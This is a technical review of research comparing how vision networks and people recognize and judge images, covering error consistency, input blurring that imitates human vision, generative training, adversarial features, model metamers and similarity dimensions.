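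Improving a model's classification can make it worse at judging distortions. Kumar, Houlsby and Kalchbrenner (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found that higher ImageNet accuracy improved the match with human judgments up to a point, but among modern networks, the more accurate ones matched people less well. Some shallow networks, and some trained for fewer than five passes through ImageNet, did as well as the best networks trained directly on human judgments. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found a similar pattern with vision transformers on TID2013, where larger size, longer training and stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures) all reduced agreement with people.

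The same network can plausibly become more human-like in its errors on sketches and less human-like in its judgments of noise. A good classifier should give a clean photograph and a noisy copy the same label, so training may teach it to ignore the noise, which a person rating the copy has to notice.

Reversals also occur outside distortion tests. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey, cites evidence that better object recognizers often match human similarity judgments less well. It also reports that a simple linear transformation of a model's representation can reduce the mismatch, which suggests that much of the relevant information is present but wrongly weighted. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), models that are more accurate on silhouettes do not necessarily agree more with the most common answer among ten people. De Paolis and Piasini (2026) found no connection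 between a network's performance on Brain-Score and how well it matches human perception of texture.

The difficulty of the pictures matters even within model-vs-human. Xu and colleagues argue that equal distortion settings are not equally hard, and that averages over all of them mix mild distortions with pictures that nobody can recognize. They measured difficulty by how far human accuracy fell from its level on undistorted pictures:

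Δ = (L_d − L_u) / s_u

Δ is (L_d − L_u)/s_u, where L_d and L_u are the average log-odds of a correct answer on distorted and undistorted pictures, and s_u is the standard deviation of the log-odds on undistorted pictures. The log-odds for accuracy a are ln(a/(1 − a)). If accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and s_u is 0.5, then Δ is about −3.1. The researchers sorted the conditions into four levels of difficulty and excluded the hardest, where people were only guessing.

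Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on mildly difficult pictures, but less human-like errors on very difficult ones. The paper's introduction mistakenly reverses this finding, but the abstract and results agree. Models that combine vision and language were the most consistent across both levels, though none matched the level of agreement between people. Someone who tested only mild distortions would therefore recommend a different architecture from someone who tested only severe ones.

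This reversal may partly result from kappa's limits. Vision transformers were often more accurate than people on easier pictures, which lowers their highest possible kappa. Convolutional networks did very badly on some of the hardest pictures, where kappa tends toward zero. These limits cannot fully explain the result, because the study averaged kappa with misclassification agreement, but a comparison of models with matched accuracies would be more convincing. The two groups also differed in more than architecture. The researchers leave open how much of the reversal is due to training, and their table lists EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the vision transformers.

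### Choosing a benchmark

The choice of dataset should depend on which human judgment the model needs to predict. TID2013 or BAPPS is suitable for testing whether a model can predict when people will notice damage from image compression, even though a model that ignores such damage may be a better classifier. NIGHTS is more relevant to an image search that should return close visual matches. THINGS or Levels comes closer to testing whether a model organizes categories as people do, provided that the model gets the same context as the participants.

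Error consistency is suited to testing whether a model will fail on the same pictures as people. Researchers should report it separately for each level of difficulty, with the human and model accuracies, the highest possible kappa and a confidence interval. Misclassification agreement is worth adding if the kind of mistake matters, for example when people check the model's answers and might overlook errors they would have made themselves. For questions about cues, removing a cue tests whether the model needs it, anagrams test whether it can use the arrangement of parts, and shape bias tests only which cue it follows when cues conflict.

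The model's training data also affects which pictures make a fair test. Model-vs-human was designed for networks trained on ImageNet, but newer models learn from huge collections of web images that may already include similar distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) offers a set of distortions for these newer models. On a standard measure of how much two image collections differ, LAION-C was about 70 from the LAION web collection, while ImageNet-C, an older set of distorted photographs, was about 40 from it. A web-trained model's high score on the older distortions may reflect familiarity with them more than a human-like ability to handle new ones.

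## Matching a model's input to what the human eye passes on

A person and a model may disagree about an image because they learned different things or because different information reached them. In the model-vs-human benchmark, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds at a size of 3 degrees of visual angle, and their eyes and early visual system weakened its fine detail before recognition began, while the model received every pixel. To separate the two causes, an experimenter can filter the model's images to imitate the losses in human vision, leave the model's weights unchanged and measure again. If the disagreement disappears, the difference in input was enough to produce it.

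Wolff and colleagues ran this control on all 17 datasets of the benchmark. An earlier workshop paper by Wolff, Rusak and Brendel, *Removing High Frequency Information Improves DNN Behavioral Alignment*, reported the basic effect.

### Blurring the test images

Their main model was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, the most human-like model they had access to. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with a text vector for each of the 16 categories, averaged over 80 phrasings. They filtered the test images in two ways. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the standard deviation σ, in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches. Resizing shrinks the image to 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarges it, which also destroys fine detail.

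| Observer and input | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, resized to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred (σ = 2.5) | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Blurring the input closed 0.09 of the 0.15 gap in error consistency without retraining. Shape bias kept rising as the blur increased, but error consistency peaked and then fell. Nearly all the other models tested, including convolutional networks, also became more consistent with people. The effect was strongest in OpenCLIP models that divide the image into small patches. Removing low frequencies instead gave low consistency, so degrading the image doesn't always help.

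The blurred model's accuracy also matched that of people, but lower accuracy alone would not have produced the gain in consistency. If OpenCLIP had lost the same 6 percentage points on randomly chosen pictures, its consistency would have fallen from 0.28 to about 0.24, according to the formula for kappa with the benchmark's averages treated as a single condition. Consistency rose to 0.37 instead, so the model's errors must have shifted toward the pictures that people get wrong.

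A blur of 2.5 pixels also reduces noise that is independent in each pixel to about 11% of its original strength, which should help a model on the benchmark's noisy pictures whether or not the blur resembles the eye's. This can't be the whole explanation, because consistency rose on all 17 datasets and most contain no such noise.

### A learned filter and the human curve

Wolff and colleagues also used optimization to find a filter, since a Gaussian blur is only one option. An adjustable number for each frequency and direction set how much of that wave the filter kept. The target was the set of right and wrong answers that would agree best with people, which the researchers had from calculating the benchmark's frontier. The procedure adjusted the filter to make the frozen model choose the correct label where the target answer was right, and to push it toward the incorrect label that already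 had the highest probability where the target answer was wrong.

The result was a low-pass filter whose effect on a picture looks the same as that of the 2.5-pixel blur. This supports the claim that a low-pass filter is close to the best choice, but the score of 0.38 is probably too high. The filter had 12,544 adjustable numbers, and the researchers both trained and tested it on the full benchmark of fewer than 12,000 images. They smoothed the filter and penalized large values to limit overfitting, but they suspect that some of its irregularities are still due to overfitting. The plain blur has only one adjustable number, so overfitting is less likely to have inflated its score of 0.37.

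To explain why blur works, they compared it with the human CSF. The standard curve applies to long viewing, and shorter presentations move its peak toward lower frequencies. They started from D. H. Kelly's 1979 model, which predicts sensitivity S from spatial frequency f and flicker rate f_t. A picture that appears for a time T and vanishes contains many flicker rates at once, so they combined the sensitivities:

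S(f, T) = [ ∫ S(f, f_t)² · T² · sinc²(π · f_t · T) df_t ]^(1/2)

Here sinc(x) is sin(x)/x. For T = 0.2 seconds, this weight first reaches zero at 5 cycles per second, so slow changes count most.

They report that the Gaussian closest to this curve has a σ of about 2.5 pixels, the same value that gave the highest consistency. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the error barely changes with the amount of blur. With the peak of the human curve set to 1, the average error stays between about 0.46 and 0.51 for every blur they plot, from 0 to 5 pixels. The error measure weights each frequency by its typical power in photographs, which falls with the square of frequency. Half of the weight therefore lies below 0.66 cycles per degree, or 2 cycles per image, where even a 5-pixel blur leaves 96% of the contrast. Much of the error probably comes from these low frequencies, because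 human sensitivity drops there and blurring doesn't reproduce the drop.

Using the human curve as the filter is a better test because nobody adjusted that curve to fit the benchmark. It gave an error consistency of 0.365, which Wolff and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from the best Gaussian filter's score. This is their strongest evidence that the gain is related to human vision.

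A threshold curve does not fully describe what the brain receives. Suppose someone's sensitivity is 200 at 4 cycles per degree and 10 at 13. A filter based on that curve would reduce contrast at 13 cycles per degree to a twentieth. But the person can see any grating at that frequency with a contrast above 0.1, and contrast constancy means that a high-contrast one will look about as strong as a grating of the same contrast at 4 cycles per degree. The filter may therefore remove details that people see clearly. Wolff and colleagues also compared the blur with the optics of the eye alone and found a reasonably good match only at low frequencies.

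They suggest that networks already have a human-like CSF for long viewing, so the blur only has to adapt it to a short exposure. This part of the explanation is doubtful because Cai and colleagues found no human-like CSF in any encoder they tested, and OpenCLIP's responses were irregular.

### Does generative training make models human-like?

The blurring result challenges an earlier explanation of why some models behave like people. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned image generators into classifiers and found that their answers were unusually human-like. A discriminative model learns to map images to labels, while a generative model learns what images look like. Their finding seemed to support theories of human vision in which the brain uses a generative model to help recognize objects.

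Two of the generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, Jaini and colleagues added noise to it and had the model reconstruct it once per category, using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this at many noise levels and chose the category whose reconstructions were closest to the original. The third, Parti, builds an image piece by piece and can directly compute how probable a picture is given each prompt, so it needs no added noise.

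| Model | Input width, pixels | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 224 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 224 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Imagen's 0.31 was the highest error consistency at the time. Wolff and colleagues attribute it to the model's 64-pixel input, which can carry at most 32 cycles per image. When they reduced OpenCLIP's images to the same size, it reached 0.35, although it is not a generative model. High error consistency therefore doesn't require generative training, and Imagen's score is no longer good evidence that generative training improves it. The other two generative models don't provide that evidence either, because they scored no higher than CLIP.

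Shape bias is harder to explain by small input size. Stable Diffusion and Parti had shape bias scores above 0.9 with inputs of 512 and 256 pixels, respectively. Stable Diffusion also coped better than Imagen with pictures that contained only high frequencies, so it had not simply lost the fine detail. Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion training teaches models to ignore fine texture because noise hides it. But Parti, which doesn't use diffusion, had almost the same shape bias as Stable Diffusion. Neither small inputs nor diffusion noise can explain the shape bias of all three generators.

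They tested their idea by adding diffusion-style noise to the training images of a ResNet-50. Its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.57, and to 0.78 when the test images also contained noise, so part of the rise again came from the test input. In the second case, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and error consistency from 0.21 to 0.18. The network followed shape more often when shape and texture conflicted, but its errors became less human-like.

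The comparison with CLIP also depends on how CLIP is prompted. Its shape bias was 0.80 with a single prompt, like the one each generator received, and 0.57 when averaged over 80 prompts. With a single prompt each, the generators score 0.12 to 0.19 higher than CLIP, less than half the gap when CLIP uses 80 prompts. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their models also differ in size, training data, resolution and language encoder, any of which could affect the results.

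### Mixing generative and discriminative training

A fairer test would change only the training objective. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this with joint energy-based models, in which a single network both classifies images and estimates how probable they are. The method splits the log-probability of an image x with a label y into two parts:

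log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first part rewards correct labels and the second rewards a good model of the images. Training maximizes a weighted sum:

L = α · c · L_G + (1 − α) · L_D

L_G is the generative part, L_D is the discriminative part, and c is a correction that keeps their influence on the network comparable. Training is purely discriminative at α = 0 and purely generative at α = 1. The researchers trained 11 networks for each domain, raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

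On all six benchmarks, the most human-like network had an intermediate α. The best value was about 0.3 for attention to the image regions that people find informative, 0.8 for matching people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and mostly 0.5 to 0.6 for the rest. These included error consistency and judgments of how glossy a surface looks. An earlier comparison on gloss had found a generative model more human-like than a discriminative one, but the two had different architectures. With the same architecture, the purely discriminative network was more human-like than the purely generative one, and a mixture was more human-like than either.

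The six-out-of-six result is weaker evidence for a balance than it appears, partly because nine of the 11 values of α are intermediate. If the scores were pure noise, an intermediate value would still do best on all six benchmarks about 30% of the time. The purely generative network also never learned from labels, which puts it at a disadvantage in any test that requires them. Comparing some generative training with none is more informative, and the mixtures did better than the network with none. Shape bias rose steadily with α, up to about 0.7 for the best mixtures, so an intermediate value is best on that benchmark only if accuracy also counts.

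All the ImageNet networks in the study received the same compressed version of each picture from a frozen autoencoder, so differences in input cannot explain why one value of α did better than another. The autoencoder on its own also did worse than the mixtures. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite the blurring result as a reason to hold other factors fixed, but their main text reports no experiment with blurred images. So we don't know whether blurring the input of the purely discriminative network would make it as human-like as the mixtures.

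Generative training may lead a network to rely less on some of the detail that a blur would remove, in which case the two could have the same result. When the researchers used a trained network to adjust a picture step by step so that the network assigned it a higher probability, fine texture faded and the overall shape remained. These adjustments raised shape bias in networks with an α of at least 0.3 and had almost no effect at α = 0.

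### A conflict with the masking results

The best blur removes frequencies on which people seem to rely. In the masking experiment, noise disrupted human recognition mainly between 28 and 56 cycles per image, with a center of 39.6. The following calculation, which is this report's own, shows how much contrast a blur of 2.5 pixels leaves in that band. For an image N pixels wide, a Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast at F cycles per image by

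H(F) = exp(−2π²σ²F²/N²)

With σ = 2.5 and N = 224, the blur leaves half of the contrast at 17 cycles per image, 15% at 28, 2% at 39.6 and less than 0.1% at 56. If the images were 256 pixels wide, as on the monitor, it would leave 23%, 5% and 0.3% at the last three frequencies. In both cases, the model becomes most human-like when the blur removes most of the contrast in the band where noise impairs human performance most.

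Image size on the retina could explain much of this. Subramanian and colleagues' online participants may have seen images larger than the benchmark's 3 degrees. If the blur stands in for a loss in the human visual system, that loss should stay fixed in cycles per degree. For a 3-degree image, the blur halves contrast at 5.6 cycles per degree. The next table shows how much contrast the same loss would leave in a larger image.

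| Width of image | At 28 cycles per image | At 39.6 | At 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 15% | 2% | less than 0.1% |
| 6 degrees | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| 10 degrees | 84% | 71% | 50% |

For a participant whose screen showed the picture at 10 degrees, most of the masking band would remain, and the conflict would largely disappear. Researchers could test this explanation by showing people the benchmark's pictures at 6 degrees instead of 3. If it is right, the best blur for a model should shrink from 2.5 pixels to about 1.25.

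Viewing time also differed, since it was unlimited in the masking experiment. A short exposure could favor low frequencies because people process coarse information first, but viewing time alone probably does not explain the conflict. Wolff and colleagues put the peak of the CSF for long viewing at about 3 cycles per degree, which is only 9 cycles per image at the benchmark's size. A short exposure also reduces accuracy only slightly on some tasks. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) describes an online experiment in which people were about 92% as accurate when they saw images for 100 milliseconds as when they saw them for 2 seconds. However, people could reach similar accuracy using different frequencies.

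Masking a band is also a different test from removing it. People may use 28 to 56 cycles per image when those frequencies are available but manage with lower ones when they are not. This would explain how people can depend on the band in one experiment and do without it in another, and it fits the finding in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that people recognized blurred pictures more accurately than three standard networks did. It would not explain why removing the band from a model's input makes the model's errors more human-like.

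The model may use the fine detail in this band to recognize textures, where people use it to sharpen outlines. Removing the detail would then stop the model from using it in a way people don't, even if it also removed information people use. In that case, the best blur would partly correct the model rather than measure the eye. A large correction of this kind is less likely because the best blur was similar for OpenCLIP models of different sizes, although it was slightly stronger for larger models and smaller patches. However, these models learned from similar data and may all use fine detail in the same way.

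To decide between these explanations, researchers could repeat the masking experiment with pictures at 3 degrees shown for 200 milliseconds, then vary picture size and exposure time separately. Until then, neither 17 nor 39.6 cycles per image is a safe general estimate of how much detail people need to recognize what a picture shows.

### What the filter does not explain

On blurred images, OpenCLIP matches the average person in accuracy and shape bias, but its error consistency with people is still 0.06 below the average between people. The remaining gap could come from what the model learned, from losses in human vision that the blur does not imitate, or from both. The blur is uniform across the picture and does not reproduce the random noise in the visual system. A better imitation of the eye might close more of the gap, so we should not attribute all of it to learning.

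The match in shape bias is also ambiguous. Blur removes much of the texture from the cat with elephant skin, so the model may name the cat because little else is left. People may also have seen little of the texture during a brief exposure at 3 degrees. A test with large pictures and unlimited time would show whether people still choose the shape when they can see the skin clearly. If they do, they prefer shape to texture, which has not been shown for the blurred model.

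Wolff and colleagues did not test longer exposures because people would make fewer errors, and more of those errors would be random slips, making error consistency harder to measure. People would also have time to move their eyes around the picture. The Brain-Score platform was not an easy alternative because it adds a gray border to the benchmark's images to make them span 8 degrees. This shrinks the picture and so already filters it. Anyone who runs this control should first check whether the testing software resizes the images.

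Blurring the input doesn't change what the model has learned. OpenCLIP's shape bias returns to 0.60 and its error consistency to 0.28 when it is given sharp pictures again. Training on degraded images is a separate intervention with different effects. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), training that imitated only the gradual sharpening of a child's vision raised shape bias from 0.34 to just 0.41.

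## Judging whether a sensitivity mismatch means a different concept

Suppose a network is much more sensitive than people to fine detail, and someone concludes that its concept of a dog differs from ours. That conclusion depends on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The difference lies in the network, not in its input. | The difference remains when the network's images have the losses of human vision, at the same size and exposure. |
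| The network relies on the fine detail and does not merely detect it. | Its answers change when an experimenter removes or alters that detail and leaves the rest of the image alone. |
| This reliance changes what the network counts as a dog. | The network and people sort some clear images differently, and altering the detail moves images into or out of the category. |
| The change matters for images the network will meet. | The disagreements also occur in a sample from the place where the network will work. |

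An animal shelter might use such a network to sort photographs. If smoothing the fur in the pictures lowers the network's accuracy, the network relies on fur. This affects how it reaches an answer, but it may still label the same animals as dogs that we would, because nearly everything with dog fur is a dog. Its category differs from ours if it fails to label a shaved poodle as a dog or labels a fur coat as one. Misclassifying shaved dogs matters more to the shelter, because it sometimes takes them in.

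A disagreement can also be an error. Someone who mistakes a dog for a fox at dusk has an ordinary concept of a dog and will usually correct the error after a better look. For a network, a better look might be a larger image or several views of the same animal. Disagreements that persist under good conditions and follow a pattern are better evidence of a different concept than scattered errors on poor images.

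### Same concept with different curves, and the reverse

A nearsighted woman without her glasses may have a sensitivity curve that differs from her neighbor's by more than some networks' curves do. Once she puts her glasses on, the two will agree that the animal across the street is a dog. The inference from a sensitivity mismatch to a different concept fails here at the first claim, because the difference lies in what reaches her retina.

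Networks can also match in sensitivity but learn different concepts. For example, two networks might have the same frozen early layers, so any contrast threshold measured there is identical. In their training pictures, every dog wears a collar and no other animal does. One network learns to identify dogs by the collar and the other by the muzzle. Both score perfectly on test pictures of the same kind, and if collars and muzzles contain equally fine detail, noise masking may not separate the networks either. They disagree on pictures of a dog without a collar or a cat with one.

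So neither a match nor a mismatch between sensitivity curves can show whether two observers share a concept. But the curves can help us choose which images to test. If a network responds strongly to frequencies that people barely see, pictures that differ only in those frequencies are good candidates for finding disagreements.

### Useful features that people don't see

The best-known evidence that networks use such signals comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

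E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose one feature, before scaling, averages +5 for dogs and −5 for cats, with a standard deviation of 5 within each class. Another averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each feature alone classifies 84% of animals correctly, and after scaling both have a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can shift each feature by 0.2, the first still classifies 83% correctly, but the second drops to 16%. Training on labels alone does not favor the first feature, because both predict the labels equally well when there is no attack.

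To test whether real images contain features of the second kind, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabeled. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and picked a new category for each at random. They then added a small adversarial perturbation that made a standard network choose the new category, and labeled the picture with it. A person might see a dog labeled "ship". A network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

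In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so all dogs might be relabelled as ships. Every feature a person could see was now paired with the wrong label, yet a model trained on these images reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 95.3% after training on the original set. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

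This is strong evidence that networks can rely on signals people don't use. It is weaker evidence that they have learned a different concept, because on ordinary photographs these signals mostly lead to the same labels people give. The network's labels differ from people's when someone alters the signals on purpose, or when the signals stop predicting the label in a new setting. Whether that matters depends on where the network is used and whether anyone has a reason to attack it.

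*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are irregular blind spots in a particular trained network. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that such cases exist, and cited an experiment in which perturbations that did not transfer to other networks were also useless for training a new one. A perturbation that fools only one network is therefore poor evidence about what networks in general have learned.

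According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some fragile features are entangled with robust ones, so a pattern that looks meaningless alone may belong to something people would recognize. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use these features in our own categories if we could recognize them. If we would, the difference is like the one between the woman without her glasses and her neighbor. If we would still refuse to call something a dog because of those features, the difference is in the concept.

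### Images a network can't tell apart

Adversarial perturbations show that a network responds to changes that people ignore. A network can also fail to respond to changes that people notice. Researchers can test for this with metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. They recorded a network's activity at one stage in response to a natural image, then adjusted the pixels of a white-noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. The activity at all later stages must then match too, as must the label. If the network discards only information that people also discard when they recognize objects, people should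 be able to name the object in the metamer.

People easily recognized metamers from the early stages of ten standard vision networks, but they performed close to chance when sorting metamers from the last stages into 16 categories. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with two speech networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

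Feather and colleagues also tried several changes that bear on texture and spatial frequency:

- Training on stylized images, which makes networks rely less on texture, did not make the metamers more recognizable.
- Penalizing rough, noisy pixel patterns while generating the metamers helped somewhat, but left them much harder to recognize than natural images.
- Adding low-pass filters inside an AlexNet, before the steps where it reduces resolution, helped a lot at intermediate stages but little at the last ones.
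- Adversarial training helped more than the penalty on rough patterns, but metamers from late stages were still not fully recognizable.

Excessive sensitivity to fine detail therefore explains at most part of the mismatch. Making a network more robust doesn't reliably fix the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognized the networks' metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. This makes sense because a robust network is insensitive to changes that people ignore, but it doesn't have to be sensitive to the changes that people notice.

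Other networks usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers as well, and they largely had trouble with the same metamers as people did. So each network seems to accept its own set of strange images, rather than sharing an alternative concept of a dog with other networks. People might have such quirks too, but nobody can measure a person's brain activity precisely enough to run the same procedure. *MAME* describes a method that instead uses people's perceptual responses to guide the search for metamers. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, since changes in training and architecture reduced them in networks.

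The metamers show that the network would classify some noise images as dogs, but not that it would mislabel any photograph the shelter is likely to receive. Passing the test would also prove little, because a system that copied its input unchanged would pass.

### How much of image space a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, try to measure how many such strange images a network accepts. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that it assigns to the class with high confidence:

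PM = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels with three color channels). To sample the set, the researchers start from random noise and adjust it step by step, raising the probability of the class until it passes 0.9.

They then measure how widely the samples spread, mainly with the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

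Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in four directions and not at all in the others, d is 4. If they vary in two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.2. A second measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbors. It gives only a lower bound for the networks, because estimating a high dimension accurately would take far more samples.

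| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, network's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| CLIP, small images of a cat | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

The nearest-neighbor measure gave a dimension of about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the standard network's samples. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that people and networks are "exponentially misaligned", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If the images a network classifies as cats fill nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them, which would explain why adversarial perturbations can be so small.

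They tested this idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies (the share of test images a network still labels correctly under attack). As the idea predicts, more robust networks had lower participation ratios, and random starting points lay farther from their perceptual manifolds. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios far above that of photographs. Almost all samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks resembled a horse, a dog or a deer. These came from classes with participation ratios between 80 and 307. The researchers judged the resemblance themselves and did not test participants.

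### Whether the comparison with photographs is fair

The network's samples come from a search for any image it classifies as a cat, while the human samples are photographs that someone chose to take. People would classify many other images as cats, including drawings and photographs with visible noise. In the strict mathematical sense, the set of images people would classify as cats also has all 3,072 dimensions, because they would still see a cat after an imperceptible change to any pixel.

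The participation ratio of the human images depends heavily on which images are chosen. Suppose a photograph of a cat, 112 pixels wide, is placed in the middle of a 224-pixel frame of random static. People would still see a cat. If the photographs alone have a participation ratio of 20 and their pixels vary as much as the static, the framed pictures have a participation ratio of about 320, which is 16 times as high but still far below 130,000.

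People can also see animals in images that start as noise. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to adjust noise images toward one of nine animal categories. People reported the intended category about 70% of the time, after a correction for inattention, though for some categories the images were often unconvincing. Photographs therefore cover too little of the range of images that people will accept as members of a category.

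The starting point also affects the network's figure. Samples from the standard network stay very close to the noise they started from, and independent noise images already spread in all 3,072 directions, so the figure of 3,060 largely reflects the starting noise. If every search had started from the same gray square, with no other source of randomness, each would have produced the same image and there would have been no spread. The experiment does establish that almost any noise image has a close neighbor that the network confidently calls a cat. The researchers found similarly short distances when they started from photographs of other classes.

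The comparison between the 18 networks is fairer because all of them went through the same procedure. But the threshold of 0.9 is stricter for robust networks, which typically give only 60–70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, and this may account for some of the drop in dimension. Part of the correlation also follows almost directly from the definition of robustness, because a robust network needs a larger change before it switches to another class, and larger changes leave less of the starting noise.

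The threshold is a bigger problem with CLIP. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, but photographs of the named object typically reach only about 0.3, so the set they measured leaves out typical photographs. They also tried a meaningless string of letters as the text and got about the same dimension as for "a photo of a bedroom". This is good evidence that CLIP will match noise to almost any text, but it also means we can learn little from the dimension about CLIP's concept of a bedroom in particular.

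Samples from standard networks have about equal power at all spatial frequencies, but so does the noise they started from, so their spectrum reveals little about those networks. Samples from more robust networks have relatively more power at low frequencies, as photographs do. The starting noise lacked this pattern, so these networks must have required some coarse structure before they became confident.

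A fairer test would show people and networks the same broad set of images, including optimized ones, and let both answer "none of these", which the CIFAR-10 networks could not do.

### People respond to adversarial perturbations too

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people have a small but reliable sensitivity to the patterns that fool networks. The case that people and networks have separate concepts would be stronger if people were completely insensitive to these patterns.

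In their clearest experiment, people saw two versions of the same picture, for example an omelet. One was perturbed to push networks toward "cat", and the other toward "truck". People had unlimited time to choose the version that looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. Because their choices changed with the question, a general preference for the sharper or less distorted image can't explain the result.

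With changes of at most 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, people chose the version that the networks favored 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect grew with stronger perturbations but remained small. When people were asked to name what a perturbed picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps. The perturbation may have made one omelet look slightly more cat-like to them without changing what they called it.

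Perturbations from two very different architectures influenced people, so Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to statistical patterns in natural images that people and networks both pick up. Edges seem to be among these patterns. Perturbations from a network based on self-attention, the mechanism in vision transformers, followed edges more closely than those from a convolutional network, and people more often judged the resulting images to be more like the target.

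Earlier studies of more visible adversarial images reached conflicting conclusions. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often anticipate which label a machine would choose, even for images that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that this agreement was weak and partly reflected educated guesses from superficial features such as color. With better controls, the agreement dropped to near chance. A person can also guess the machine's label correctly without the image looking like that object to them.

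Gaziv and colleagues found a much larger effect with stronger perturbations from an adversarially trained network. About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same strength from a standard network had almost no effect on people. That strength was equivalent to changing each pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255. People needed perturbations about twice as strong as a comparable robust network did to be equally affected.

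A person who answers "dog" for these images is probably not making a mistake, because the picture now contains some of the features that make things look like dogs. The changes made using the adversarially trained network affect how both people and the network classify the image. This is better evidence of overlap than the 52% result, because people named the object instead of only choosing which of two omelets seemed more cat-like. It doesn't show that the two categories have the same boundaries, especially since people still find the metamers of such networks hard to recognize.

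### Comparing what similarity judgments depend on

Researchers can also compare concepts more directly by asking which properties determine what people and networks group together. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, using 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from the THINGS collection. They simulated 20 million choices for the convolutional network VGG-16. From each set of three images, they paired the two with the most similar activity in a late layer and treated the third as the odd one out.

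They then looked for a small number of dimensions that could predict each set of choices. Every object gets a weight of zero or more on each dimension, and objects with high weights on the same dimensions count as similar. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Raters who did not know whether a dimension came from people or the network labeled most of the human dimensions as semantic, meaning they concerned what an object is or does. They labeled more of the network's dimensions as visual, such as "round" or "green", or as a mix of the two.

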